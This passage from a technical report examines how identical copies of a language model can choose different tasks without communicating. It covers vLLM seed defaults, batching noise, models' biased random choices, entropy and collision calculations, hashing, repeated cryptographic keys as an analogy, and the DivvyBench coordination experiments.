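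The Gumbel-max method avoids this problem because each random number belongs to a token, whatever the other tokens' ranges are. Daliri and colleagues show that two parties who use it with the same random numbers agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). They therefore differ with probability at most

2d / (1 + d).

For d = 0.001, the bound is just under 0.2%. The exact formula gives 0.13% for the three-token example. No method can bring the figure below d, and no method that works without communication can guarantee a figure below the bound for every pair of distributions.

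If d were 0.001 at every step, the probability that the copies differ would be 1% to 2% within the first 10 tokens and 63% to 86% within the first 1,000. Copies with the same seed can therefore diverge over a long text. This fits the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues, who got 12 different texts from 12 hardware and batch settings with fixed seeds.

The value of d varies a lot from step to step. Suppose two tokens have equal probability and rounding raises one logit by 0.0625, the gap between adjacent BF16 values at typical logit sizes. That token's probability moves from 0.5 to about 0.516, so d is about 0.016. If the leading token has a probability of 99.9%, the same error gives a d of only about 0.00006.

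Sharing a seed matters most when the copies choose a task immediately. Suppose tasks A and B are equally likely and the copies' logits differ by one rounding step. With independent random numbers, the copies choose the same task half the time. With a shared seed, they do so more than 98% of the time, because with two options both sampling methods make the copies differ with probability d.

Larger differences in hardware make d larger. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the probability of every possible answer when a model has to name a random integer, on both an NVIDIA graphics card and a Mac Mini that used a different number format. Across 3,715 combinations of model, prompt and sampling settings, the median distance d between the two machines' distributions was 0.0167, and one in ten distances was above 0.0707. If both machines drew the integer in one step by the Gumbel-max method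 with shared random numbers, they would disagree at most 3.3% of the time at the median distance and at most 13% at a distance of 0.0707. Two servers with the same type of GPU should disagree much less.

### What servers do by default

In vLLM, servers and requests have separate seeds. According to luyuzhe111 (2025), a contributor to the project, a request sent without a seed has no generator of its own, so the sampler uses the random state of the worker, the process that runs the model on a GPU. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives 0 as the default seed for every worker, and operators can change it but can't leave it unset.

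Until 2025, vLLM had no fixed seed by default. When a model ran on several GPUs, each worker could sample a different token, and the server used only the first worker's. This caused problems for speculative decoding, in which all the workers must have the same tokens, so WoosukKwon (2025) set the default seed to 0. WoosukKwon noted that, as a side effect, separate runs that used to give entirely different outputs could now produce the same first few outputs.

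Two new vLLM servers with default settings start from the same random state. If each server receives one copy and no other requests, both copies may draw the same random numbers and choose the same task, even at temperature 1. Different traffic would use up the servers' random numbers at different rates, so the copies would no longer draw matching sequences. The risk of matching choices is greatest on quiet servers, where batching also produces the least variation. Two copies on one server avoid this problem because they draw different numbers from the shared state.

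An operator can't count on the repetition either, because vLLM does not guarantee reproducible results by default. On a live service, batch-invariant mode is the only supported way to get them. Offline users can instead turn off multiprocessing, which makes the scheduling deterministic. In both cases, results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

Other programs avoid a shared default. Modular's inference software uses a cryptographically secure random value as the seed if the user doesn't set one. In verl, a reinforcement learning program, each replica of the inference engine adds its own number to the base seed so that the replicas produce different outputs (*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*). An operator who runs identical agents on several vLLM servers could vary each server's seed in the same way.

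Customers of a hosted model may have less control over sampling. Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested several models at their recommended temperatures in *String Seed of Thought*, but they couldn't set the temperature for o4-mini because OpenAI did not let users change it for its reasoning models. Customers under such a restriction can't switch to greedy decoding or raise the temperature to make copies differ more.

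### Why random tokens need not give a random choice

Independent seeds don't guarantee that copies choose different tasks. The sampler draws from the model's probabilities, so if the model gives task A a probability of 99%, both copies choose A about 98% of the time. Models are bad at choosing at random, so telling each copy to do so is not a reliable remedy.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked gpt-4o for random picks at temperature 1, 200 times in each of several formats. The last two columns of the table follow from squaring the probabilities.

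| Request | Favourite answer | Share of calls | Chance that two calls agree | Chance with fair picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | At least 61% | 1% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | At least 94% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | At least 22% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 74.5% | 50% |

Adding more options barely helps two copies choose differently if the model keeps choosing the same one. When gpt-4o was told not to pick 42, its preference shifted to 37, which it picked in 52% of calls. Two copies that follow the same instruction to avoid an obvious choice may therefore both pick the next most obvious one.

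Jang and colleagues also rule out raising the temperature as a simple fix. When they asked for one option 70% of the time and the other 30%, or for similar mixtures, the gap between the two leading logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average total variation distance from the requested probabilities only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.43. The distance was just 0.03 when the researchers asked the model to write down the probabilities instead of choosing an option.

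Ansari shows that the bias comes from the models, not the sampler. Each integer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the usual ways to write it, including the probability that the model stops there, so that "1" doesn't also count as the start of "17". Trimming unlikely tokens, a common sampler setting, made the choices only slightly less uniform. Training models to follow instructions made them less uniform in all 15 pairs of models tested. For integers from 1 to 30, one small Gemma model's distance from a uniform choice rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. When its answer had to begin with "Answer:", the trained version gave 17 a probability that rounded to 1.000. Trained models also almost never chose the ends of the range or multiples of 10.

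Jang and colleagues tracked this effect through the training of OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage. The distance from the requested probabilities rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive training stages. Additional training on ordinary text did not have this effect on a Qwen model, so the cause appears to be training to follow instructions. Base models are usually much closer to uniform, though they aren't reliable either.

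The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to choose uniformly from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". The models tended to choose "up" when the options were listed in that order, but "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first. Giving each copy a differently shuffled task list could therefore reduce collisions, but only if something outside the model does the shuffling.

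One of their tests resembles choosing a task. The model plays a security guard that must inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, while an attacker learns its habits and attacks the server it inspects least. If the guard chose fairly, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls, the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The latter two models each inspected one of the servers in only about 1 call in 1,000, so copies that divided work this way would almost never pick up the corresponding task.

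When Gu and colleagues listed a model's earlier picks in its prompt, its picks became much closer to uniform overall, but it tended to avoid its recent ones. This doesn't help two copies that needed to pick differently but both picked A, because both are likely to pick B next.

The bias varies by language and task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose integers from −10 to 10 almost uniformly when prompted in English but always gave the same answer in Chinese. Most models were close to uniform when they chose a four-digit PIN. An operator might therefore have each copy write a PIN and choose A if it is even, though a nearly uniform distribution of PINs doesn't guarantee that odd and even ones are equally common. But *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a larger test of 11 models on 15 statistical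 distributions, in which 10 models failed on every distribution when the requests were independent.

### When the copies invent their own tasks

Instead of giving copies a list to choose from, an operator may ask each one to propose a research idea or find its own part of a problem, tasks with a huge number of possible answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such open-ended requests in more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request at temperature 1.

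They measured similarity by converting each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing the vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

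These similarity scores make the answers look more alike than they are. Misaki and Akiba counted distinct answers instead. The most direct challenge to the scores is *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the average similarity of about 0.8 but also found that answers to the same request usually scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

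When copies of a model need to divide work, the share of answers with the same main idea is a more useful measure than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two of these picked at random would both use the river at least 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so other requests may produce fewer matching answers.

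Rewording the request to ask for surprising images, or to tell the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers became impossible to classify.

### Random strings written by the model

Misaki and Akiba try to get a fair choice from the sampler indirectly, by prompting the model to write a random string and then calculate its answer from that string. A common calculation adds up the numeric codes of the characters and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. If a copy is choosing between two tasks, a remainder of 0 can stand for task A and 1 for task B. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the copy takes task B.

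The sum of the character codes can be almost equally likely to be odd or even when the individual codes are biased. If each character independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code, the chance that the sum of 16 codes is odd differs from one half by less than one in a million.

The next table shows how far the answers were from a fair choice, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence in thousandths, where 0 is a perfect match. Each figure is an average over ten sets of 100 answers, so even an ordinary random-number generator doesn't score exactly 0.

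| Model | Coin flip: plain request | Coin flip: with string | Three options: plain request | Three options: with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.97 | 2.91 | 136.03 | 15.33 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 | 4.41 | 60.55 | 7.09 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.30 | 0.94 | 67.14 | 10.34 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.43 | 3.39 | 104.64 | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.09 | 3.03 | 106.30 | 4.98 |
| Random-number generator | 1.85 | | 3.36 | |

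The string greatly improved every model's choice among rock, paper and scissors. It made QwQ-32B's coin flips slightly worse, but by less than the variation between sets. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail to carry out the calculation correctly. Others take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings the bias back.

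Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. None of the models used the 95 available characters uniformly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If the first eight characters are always the same, only the other eight can make two copies choose differently.

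Their own method has the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them character by character. A position gives a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If the two characters are independent and come from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be higher, however uneven that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so the chance of a 1 is

(1 − chance of a tie) / 2.

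With ties 4% of the time, this is 48%. The model then reads the string of bits as a fraction between 0 and 1 and converts it into a sample. Guo and colleagues compared their method with a plain request and the single random string, using five models and five continuous distributions. Their method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 cases. But Misaki and Akiba designed the single string mainly for choices from a list, so the result doesn't show that the single string is too biased to divide two tasks.

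Neither method creates private randomness. The strings differ between copies only because the sampler drew different random numbers. Misaki and Akiba define their task with a different seed for every call. They also had a model write strings at temperature 0 and found that longer reasoning made the strings more complex. Two identical copies on a deterministic server would still write the same complex string and choose the same task. But with independent seeds, the method can turn many small differences in the tokens into a nearly fair choice.

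### Random numbers from outside the model

An external tool can give different random numbers to copies that decode greedily. If the tool returns 0.2 to one copy and 0.8 to the other, their inputs differ, so they can behave differently from then on. Ansari advises using an external generator for choices that need to be random.

Models can usually use a supplied random number to make a random choice. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, and asked it for a random colour. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly chose the fifth colour, purple. In their tests, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters made uniform choices from a list in this way, but the two smallest didn't. Misaki and Akiba found that putting a fresh random string in each prompt also improved the choices, although strings written by the model worked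 better when the options had unequal probabilities.

Using a code tool to draw random numbers may not make identical copies choose differently if the tool always starts from the same seed. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw a number. The code looked correct and set no seed, but separate runs kept returning the same result, probably because the sandbox started from a fixed seed each time. Two copies using that sandbox to choose a task would have chosen the same one every time.

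Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers, which is a serious weakness for copies that start together. The researchers suggest giving models a sampler that remembers its state between calls, so that each request gets the next number. If the copies shared this sampler, it would also prevent them from starting at the same point in the sequence.

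Guo and colleagues object that outside generators hide a model's inability to sample. That objection matters for measuring what models can do, but copies that only need to divide work can use randomness from any source, as long as it is independent across copies.

Even with fair random numbers, two copies choosing between two tasks collide half the time. An operator who can put a different random number in each prompt can just as easily put in a different label, along with a rule that assigns tasks by label, and avoid collisions altogether. Random numbers are more useful when nobody knows in advance how many copies will run or which tasks will be left.

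## How much usable randomness accidental divergence supplies

Rounding differences occur on any busy server without setup, whereas someone has to set up an outside source of random numbers. Whether identical copies can use these differences to divide work depends on what the copies need from a random source and how much of that the differences provide.

### What copies need from a random source

Copies need random draws that are independent of each other, and rounding differences only partly provide this independence. Copies on separate busy servers are batched with different requests, so their rounding can differ, but copies that share every batch usually produce the same output.

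The draws also have to be unpredictable enough to differ often. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 texts from one prompt, and where the texts first diverged, 992 continued one way and 8 the other, which is far from an even split.

Divergence is useless if it starts after the copies have chosen a task. Those 1,000 texts were identical for their first 102 tokens. If copies behaved the same way on a prompt that made them name a task within their first hundred tokens, they would all name the same one.

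The difference must also affect the decision. Let D be the chance that two copies' texts differ before they decide, and let a be the share of texts that lead to task A. If copies with different texts decide independently, they choose different tasks with probability

D × 2a(1 − a).

With D at 95%, this is 47.5% when the model is evenly split between the tasks, 17% when it chooses A 90% of the time, and 1.9% when it chooses A 99% of the time. Once the texts are long enough to diverge, the model's preference affects this figure far more than any further rounding does.

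An operator who relies on the differences between copies also needs them to survive software changes, and switching to batch-invariant kernels removes them. Other updates change results but don't add differences between copies, because copies that move to a new kernel together change in the same way.

Separate sampler seeds do better on most of these points, although a strong preference for one task defeats them too.

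### Measuring weak randomness

Suppose a source produces outcome i with probability pᵢ. Its entropy, in bits, is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a source that always gives the same outcome has none. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, a US government standard, use a more cautious measure called min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome:

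H_min = −log₂ (max pᵢ).

Copies that divide work need to know how often two independent draws match. This is the collision probability,

c = Σᵢ pᵢ².

Shannon entropy can be a poor guide to c, the probability that two copies make the same choice. Suppose a model chooses task A 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,024 other tasks. Its choice has about 1.47 bits of entropy, more than a fair coin flip, yet two copies both choose A 81% of the time. Min-entropy, which is only 0.15 bits here, is a safer guide because c can't exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. If a source has at least one bit of min-entropy, two copies using it match at most half the time.

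At token 103 of the Feynman texts, the two continuations had probabilities of about 0.992 and 0.008. Two independent draws therefore differ about 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.992² − 0.008² ≈ 0.016).

| | Split at token 103 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.067 bits | 1 bit |
| Min-entropy | 0.012 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance that two draws differ | 1.6% | 50% |
| Average tries until they differ | 63 | 2 |
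| Tries for a 99% chance of differing | 288 | 7 |

Eight texts are a small sample. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of the rarer wording would be about 0.35% to 1.6%, so the average number of tries could be from about 32 to 145.

The full texts contain much more randomness. Among the 1,000 runs there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. Treating these shares as probabilities gives limits on how often two copies would write exactly the same 1,000 tokens:

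- The collision probability is lowest when all 80 texts are equally common. It is then 80 × (1/80)² = 1/80, or 1.25%.
- No text has a probability above 0.078, so Σᵢ pᵢ² is at most 0.078 × Σᵢ pᵢ, or 7.8%.

One text appeared 78 times and 79 others appeared between 1 and 78 times each, which narrows the chance that two copies produce the same text to between 1.7% and 7.2%. The min-entropy is about 3.7 bits. If any difference in wording were enough to send two copies to different tasks, generating a thousand tokens would nearly always separate them.

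### When both copies see the same load

These figures depend on the two requests being independent. But batching noise comes from the server's changing load, and two copies that start together may run under the same load. The published counts don't show which requests shared a batch, so the eight unusual texts could have come from eight separate moments or from a single one.

Suppose the probability pᵢ of each outcome depends on the load, and that copies draw independently once the load is fixed. Copies that see the same load then match with probability

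c = Σᵢ (p̄ᵢ² + Var(pᵢ)),

where p̄ᵢ is the average of pᵢ over different loads and Var(pᵢ) is its variance. Copies that run at unrelated times match with probability Σᵢ p̄ᵢ². Sharing the load adds the variance, so under these assumptions it can only make matches more likely.

For example, suppose a server is in an unusual state 1% of the time. A copy writes "New York City" with probability 80% in that state and never writes it in the normal state. The phrase then appears in 0.8% of runs, as in the experiment. Copies that run at unrelated times differ at token 103 in 1.6% of cases, but copies that run together differ in only 0.01 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32%. If the unusual state made the phrase certain, copies that ran together would never differ there.

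Retries have the same weakness. The average of 63 tries is correct only if each try is an independent draw, but two copies that retry a second later may run under almost the same load. The prompt will usually have changed too, because it now records the collision, and the new margin between the tasks could be larger or smaller. To measure how often copies separate, an operator should therefore run pairs together, as in practice, and count how often each pair chooses different tasks. The variety across a thousand separate runs can greatly overestimate this rate.

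### The best that random choice can do

Even perfect random numbers leave some collisions. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan and colleagues prove a limit for N agents that each choose one of K tasks, drawing independently from the same distribution. They all choose different tasks with probability at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) ⋯ (1 − (N − 1)/K).

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem. The second agent must avoid one task, the third must avoid two, and so on. The proof uses a standard result, Maclaurin's inequality, to show that the agents do best when every task is equally likely. The limit falls quickly as the team grows:

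| Copies | Tasks | Best chance that all choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 20.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.24% |

The formula depends only on the numbers of agents and tasks, so no model, shared prompt, temperature or better source of noise can beat it.

Copies can do better if they have different distributions. Yuan and colleagues show that for two agents the limit becomes

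1 − (1 − δ)² / K,

where δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Accidental differences in arithmetic barely change this. When Ansari compared two quite different machines, the median distance was 0.0167, which would raise the limit for eight tasks from 87.5% to 87.9%. If labels send the copies to entirely separate sets of tasks, δ is 1 and the limit is 100%.

### Two copies and eight tasks

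Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench, in which two agents have ten steps to complete eight tasks. In its competitive version, both agents choose a task at the same time, without exchanging messages, and complete it only if the other agent chose a different one. If both choose the same task, they lose the step. A perfectly coordinated pair needs four steps, while one agent working alone needs eight.

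Suppose both copies choose uniformly at random from the tasks that remain. With m tasks left, they collide with probability 1/m and otherwise complete two. To finish in four steps, they must avoid a collision with eight, six, four and two tasks left, which has probability

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27.

They finish in exactly five steps if they collide once, at any of the four stages. This adds 0.27 × (1/8 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/2), or about 0.28. Counting every way to have up to six collisions gives the rest:

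| Steps allowed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing | 27% | 56% | 76% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

The pair takes 8/7 + 6/5 + 4/3 + 2 steps on average, or about 5.7. The last two tasks account for two of those steps, because the copies choose between them at random and pick the same one half the time.

Yuan and colleagues give the figure of 0.27 and argue that random separation never becomes reliable, because every collision uses up a step. That is right for a team with no steps to spare. But a team choosing uniformly and independently at random would finish within the test's ten-step limit about 98% of the time, so a team that often fails must be choosing far from uniformly, or not independently.

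Copies that rely on numerical noise do much worse. If they choose different tasks with probability q at each step, they need 4/q steps on average.

| Chance of different choices per step | Average steps | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 83% |
| 20% | 20 | 12% |
| 10% | 40 | 1.3% |
| 1.6%, as at token 103 | 252 | About 1 in 80,000 |

At 50%, the pair is no faster on average than one copy alone. Below that, the pair is slower, because the second copy spoils more tasks than it completes.

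In real work, two copies choosing the same task often does less harm. If the operator can discard the duplicate result, each step still completes at least one task, and the average is 1 + q tasks per step as long as enough tasks remain. The second copy does no harm, but with q at 1.6% it adds almost nothing. The agents that overwrote each other's fixes to the Linux kernel build were somewhere between these two cases.

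### What hashing and repetition can extract

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, so the output can't contain more entropy than the input. Engineers use such functions to concentrate weak randomness. Sönmez Turan and colleagues call this step conditioning and estimate the entropy of w samples with h bits each as w × h bits. By that estimate, one bit of min-entropy from the split at token 103 would take 87 runs.

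Simple repetition shows how this works. Suppose each copy starts n separate runs of the Feynman prompt, counts how many say "New York City", and takes task B if the count is odd. With p = 0.008, the count is odd with probability

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

This probability is 0.8% for one run, 40% for 100 runs and 49.6% for 300. Two copies that use 100 runs each would choose different tasks 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from fair coins. But each copy has to generate over 10,000 tokens to make one choice, and all its runs must be independent of each other and of the other copy's runs.

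A long text is a cheaper source because it contains many possible splits. Suppose each copy writes 1,000 tokens about Feynman, hashes the text to a single bit and uses that bit to choose a task. The copies collide if their texts match, which happens with probability c, and half the time otherwise. Averaged over possible hash functions, the chance of a collision is

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

With c between 1.25% and 7.8%, that is 50.6% to 53.9%, again close to a fair coin.

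A busy server may supply enough randomness to divide two tasks between copies, as long as the requests are independent. Hashing also solves the problem of the model's preferences, because two wordings with the same meaning can hash to different tasks.

Hashing can't separate copies that have written the same text, and it can hide this failure. One copy's task choices over many different prompts would look like fair coin flips even if the other copy were making exactly the same choices. A copy that can run a hash function in a code tool can usually get a random number from the operating system instead.

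### Noise sources that engineers trust

Sönmez Turan and colleagues distinguish physical noise sources, which use dedicated hardware, from non-physical ones, which use system data such as the clock. CPU timing jitter, the small variation in how long a processor takes to run the same code, counts as non-physical when a program measures it with the system's clock. Like batching noise, it is a by-product of a complicated machine. But a generator based on jitter can read the timings directly and collect as many as it needs before anyone uses the result, while rounding differences in a language model usually change the output only when two tokens nearly tie.

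The standard also requires designers to explain where the unpredictability comes from, how much there is, and why the amount stays steady in normal use. Designers would struggle to explain any of this for batching noise, because its strength depends on the model, the prompt, the kernels and the number of other users, and it can vanish when traffic is low.

One required test checks whether a source produces related sequences each time it restarts, which can happen even if it looks random over one long run. Testers restart the source 1,000 times and record 1,000 samples after each restart. They estimate the min-entropy twice, once with the samples ordered run by run and once with them grouped by their position in the run. The source fails if either estimate is less than half the estimate made before the restarts. Two copies given the same prompt are like two restarts, so their usable randomness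 depends on how much their outputs differ at the same position.

Sönmez Turan and colleagues also give no credit for noise sources beyond the main one, because it is hard to add up the randomness from sources that depend on each other, such as network packet arrivals and hard-drive access times. A server's batch sizes and cache contents depend on the same stream of requests, so adding their contributions could likewise overstate the total.

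Engineered sources have health tests that raise an alarm if the noise fails. OpenTitan, a design for a hardware security chip, runs four such tests on the raw output of its noise source, according to its *Theory of Operation*. Weak noise is hard to monitor this way. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so a run of 20 is good evidence of a fault. With the split at token 103, an operator would need to see "Queens" about 1,720 times in a row for equally strong evidence. If an update made a server deterministic, the operator would take a long time to notice from the outputs alone.

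In one respect these standards are much stricter than copies need. NIST, which publishes them, treats a string as fully random only if each bit has at least 1 − 2⁻³² bits of entropy, because the string may have to protect a secret. Copies that divide tasks have no secret to protect, so a small bias does little harm as long as they choose independently. If two copies each flip a coin to choose between two tasks, and each coin lands heads 55% of the time, their chance of choosing the same task rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

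### Repeated keys on network devices

Repeated encryption keys show how accidental randomness can fail. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) collected keys from 12.8 million hosts that use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 10.2 million that use SSH. About 44,000 of the TLS hosts shared keys with others, apparently because they had too little randomness when generating them. Most of the vulnerable machines were devices such as routers and firewalls, which often create their keys automatically the first time they start.

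The randomness probably arrived too late for many of these devices. Linux gathered unpredictable events in a pool, but didn't pass them to the generator that programs used until it had counted 192 bits of randomness. In a typical start-up on one test machine, this took 66 seconds, and the SSH server had already drawn its seed by then. Heninger and colleagues then disabled some sources of randomness to imitate a simple device and started the machine 1,000 times. The generator's output was entirely predictable when the SSH server would start.

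Some devices diverged halfway through making an RSA key, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, mixed the current time in seconds into its random state as it searched for the primes. Two devices that started in the same state found the same first prime, but if the clock ticked over during the search for the second, they could find different second primes. Anyone could then compare the two keys, find the shared prime and break both. Copies of a model that choose the same task and then write different plans for it have also diverged too late, because they needed to differ in their choice of task.

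Other devices stayed synchronized for much longer. Dropbear, a small SSH program, drew a seed once and then updated its state with a counter. Heninger and colleagues found two hosts on the internet that were producing the same sequence of supposedly random values. They moved one host ahead by sending it several requests, then sent the other host the same number of requests, and it caught up. The two were still synchronized an hour later.

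The amount of randomness also depended on details that few people would have thought to check. Linux had stopped collecting the timing of hardware interrupts, which probably made the problem worse on devices without a keyboard or disk. It gained some randomness by accident because the developers had not put a lock around one step, so two threads that reached it at once could change the pool unpredictably. The system did not count this randomness, and a device with a single processor core might never get it. A later version could have removed it by adding the lock, much as changing an inference kernel can remove the differences between copies of a model.

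How much randomness is enough depends on its use. Heninger and colleagues found 576 IBM management devices whose keys all came from nine primes. That allows 36 different keys, which appeared about equally often, so two devices shared a key with probability of about 1/36, or 2.8%. This falls within the range for two full Feynman texts. It was far too little randomness for 576 devices that each needed a secret key, but it would be plenty for two copies choosing between two tasks, provided their draws were independent.

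Hastings, Fried and Heninger report in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that Linux developers fixed the gap at start-up, but weak keys remained common. Heninger and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, putting a random seed in each device at the factory, where manufacturers sometimes already give each one a unique network address. An operator can likewise start copies of a model with a different seed in each request.

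## Experiments with identical agents that must divide work

DivvyBench, the test from *Theory of Scene*, is the closest experiment to the example of two copies and two tasks. It gives two agents ten steps to complete eight tasks. Yuan and colleagues ran it in September 2026 in three scenarios: robots picking up coloured balls, drones surveying a grid, and household robots searching a flat. At each step, the agents must choose different targets in the Competitive setting and the same target in the Cooperative setting. The Mixed setting has four competitive targets and four cooperative ones. An agent can also wait instead of choosing a target.

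Both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model served with vLLM on four H100 GPUs. The researchers switched off the model's long reasoning, so each agent wrote a short structured reply that described the scene, planned a division of the work and ended with an action. If the program couldn't parse a reply, the agent waited. Each setting had 150 episodes, 50 per scenario. Each scenario's layout was fixed, so all 50 of its episodes began the same way.

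### Identical prompts at temperature 0

In one condition, both agents received the same description of themselves and decoded greedily. They finished one of 150 Competitive episodes and took nothing on 80.5% of their steps. In the Cooperative setting, the same agents finished every episode without wasting a step.

By Angluin's argument, two copies that stayed identical would have wasted every step. The Competitive result is close to that, but in 19.5% of steps, or about two per episode, the agents took at least one target, so they must have made different choices.

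With greedy decoding, numerical noise in the server probably first made the identical agents diverge. The noise could have come from changing batches, reused cached text or the way the four GPUs combined their sums.

An unnoticed difference between the two prompts would have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues do not test either explanation. One test would be to repeat the episodes on a server with a deterministic mode that works for this model. If noise was the only cause, the agents would then take nothing in any Competitive step.

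Noise needs to separate the agents only once per episode. If one agent takes the red ball and the other takes the blue one, the next prompt includes that history, so from then on each agent reads a different account of what it and its partner did. The 19.5% therefore probably overstates how often noise separated agents that were still identical.

### Sampling and labels

The experiment also varied the temperature and the agents' descriptions. The table gives the share of Competitive episodes the agents finished, with the share of wasted steps in brackets.

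| Description of the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.7% (80.5%) | 12.7% (53.1%) | 11.3% (51.5%) |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% (24.4%) | 99.3% (19.5%) | 99.3% (20.4%) |
| Leader and Follower | 100% (9.3%) | 99.3% (15.4%) | 99.3% (15.1%) |

Random sampling helped little. Agents that chose fairly and independently would finish about 98% of episodes, but these finished about one in eight. The result shows only that this model's own sampling was a poor substitute for a real distinction between the agents, though Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness never substitutes for one. Language models choose unevenly even when asked to choose at random, and these agents were instead told to put the targets in a shared order and take the share that matched their role. Two agents with no role may well both have started at the top of that order.

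Waiting probably made failure more likely. At temperature 0.7, agents with identical descriptions took at least one target in almost half their steps. If both agents had taken a target in each of those steps, four would have finished an episode, so a failed episode could have had at most three. But the reported rates imply that failed episodes averaged about four or more. So in many steps, one agent must have taken a target while the other waited or wrote an unreadable reply. This can leave a single target at the end, which the agents can take only if one of them waits again.

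The agents nearly always finished when they had labels. The prompt also gave them the rule needed to use the labels, telling each agent to take its role's share and leave the rest to its partner. Agents labeled A0 and A1 wasted more steps than agents labeled Leader and Follower, although both pairs of labels carry one bit of information. This may be because the words "Leader" and "Follower" suggest who chooses first.

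Asking the agents to predict each other was less effective. In another comparison, all the agents had the Leader and Follower labels and a temperature of 0.7. With a plain prompt for the single most useful action, they finished 40.7% of Competitive episodes. With a prompt to predict their partner's choice and respond to it, they finished 72.7%. After the first step, these predictions were right only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the Cooperative setting. An agent can easily predict a copy of itself when both want the same target, but when each tries to avoid the other, a correct prediction changes the choice it was meant to predict.

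### Different lists and different instructions

Yuan and colleagues also changed the order in which one agent saw the targets and told both agents that their lists might differ. The next table shows the share of episodes finished, again with labels and a temperature of 0.7.

| Prompt | Second agent's list | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same order | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
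| Plain | Reversed | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Plain | Shuffled | 92.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Theory of Scene | Same order | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Theory of Scene | Reversed | 99.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Theory of Scene | Shuffled | 99.3% | 92.0% | 80.7% |

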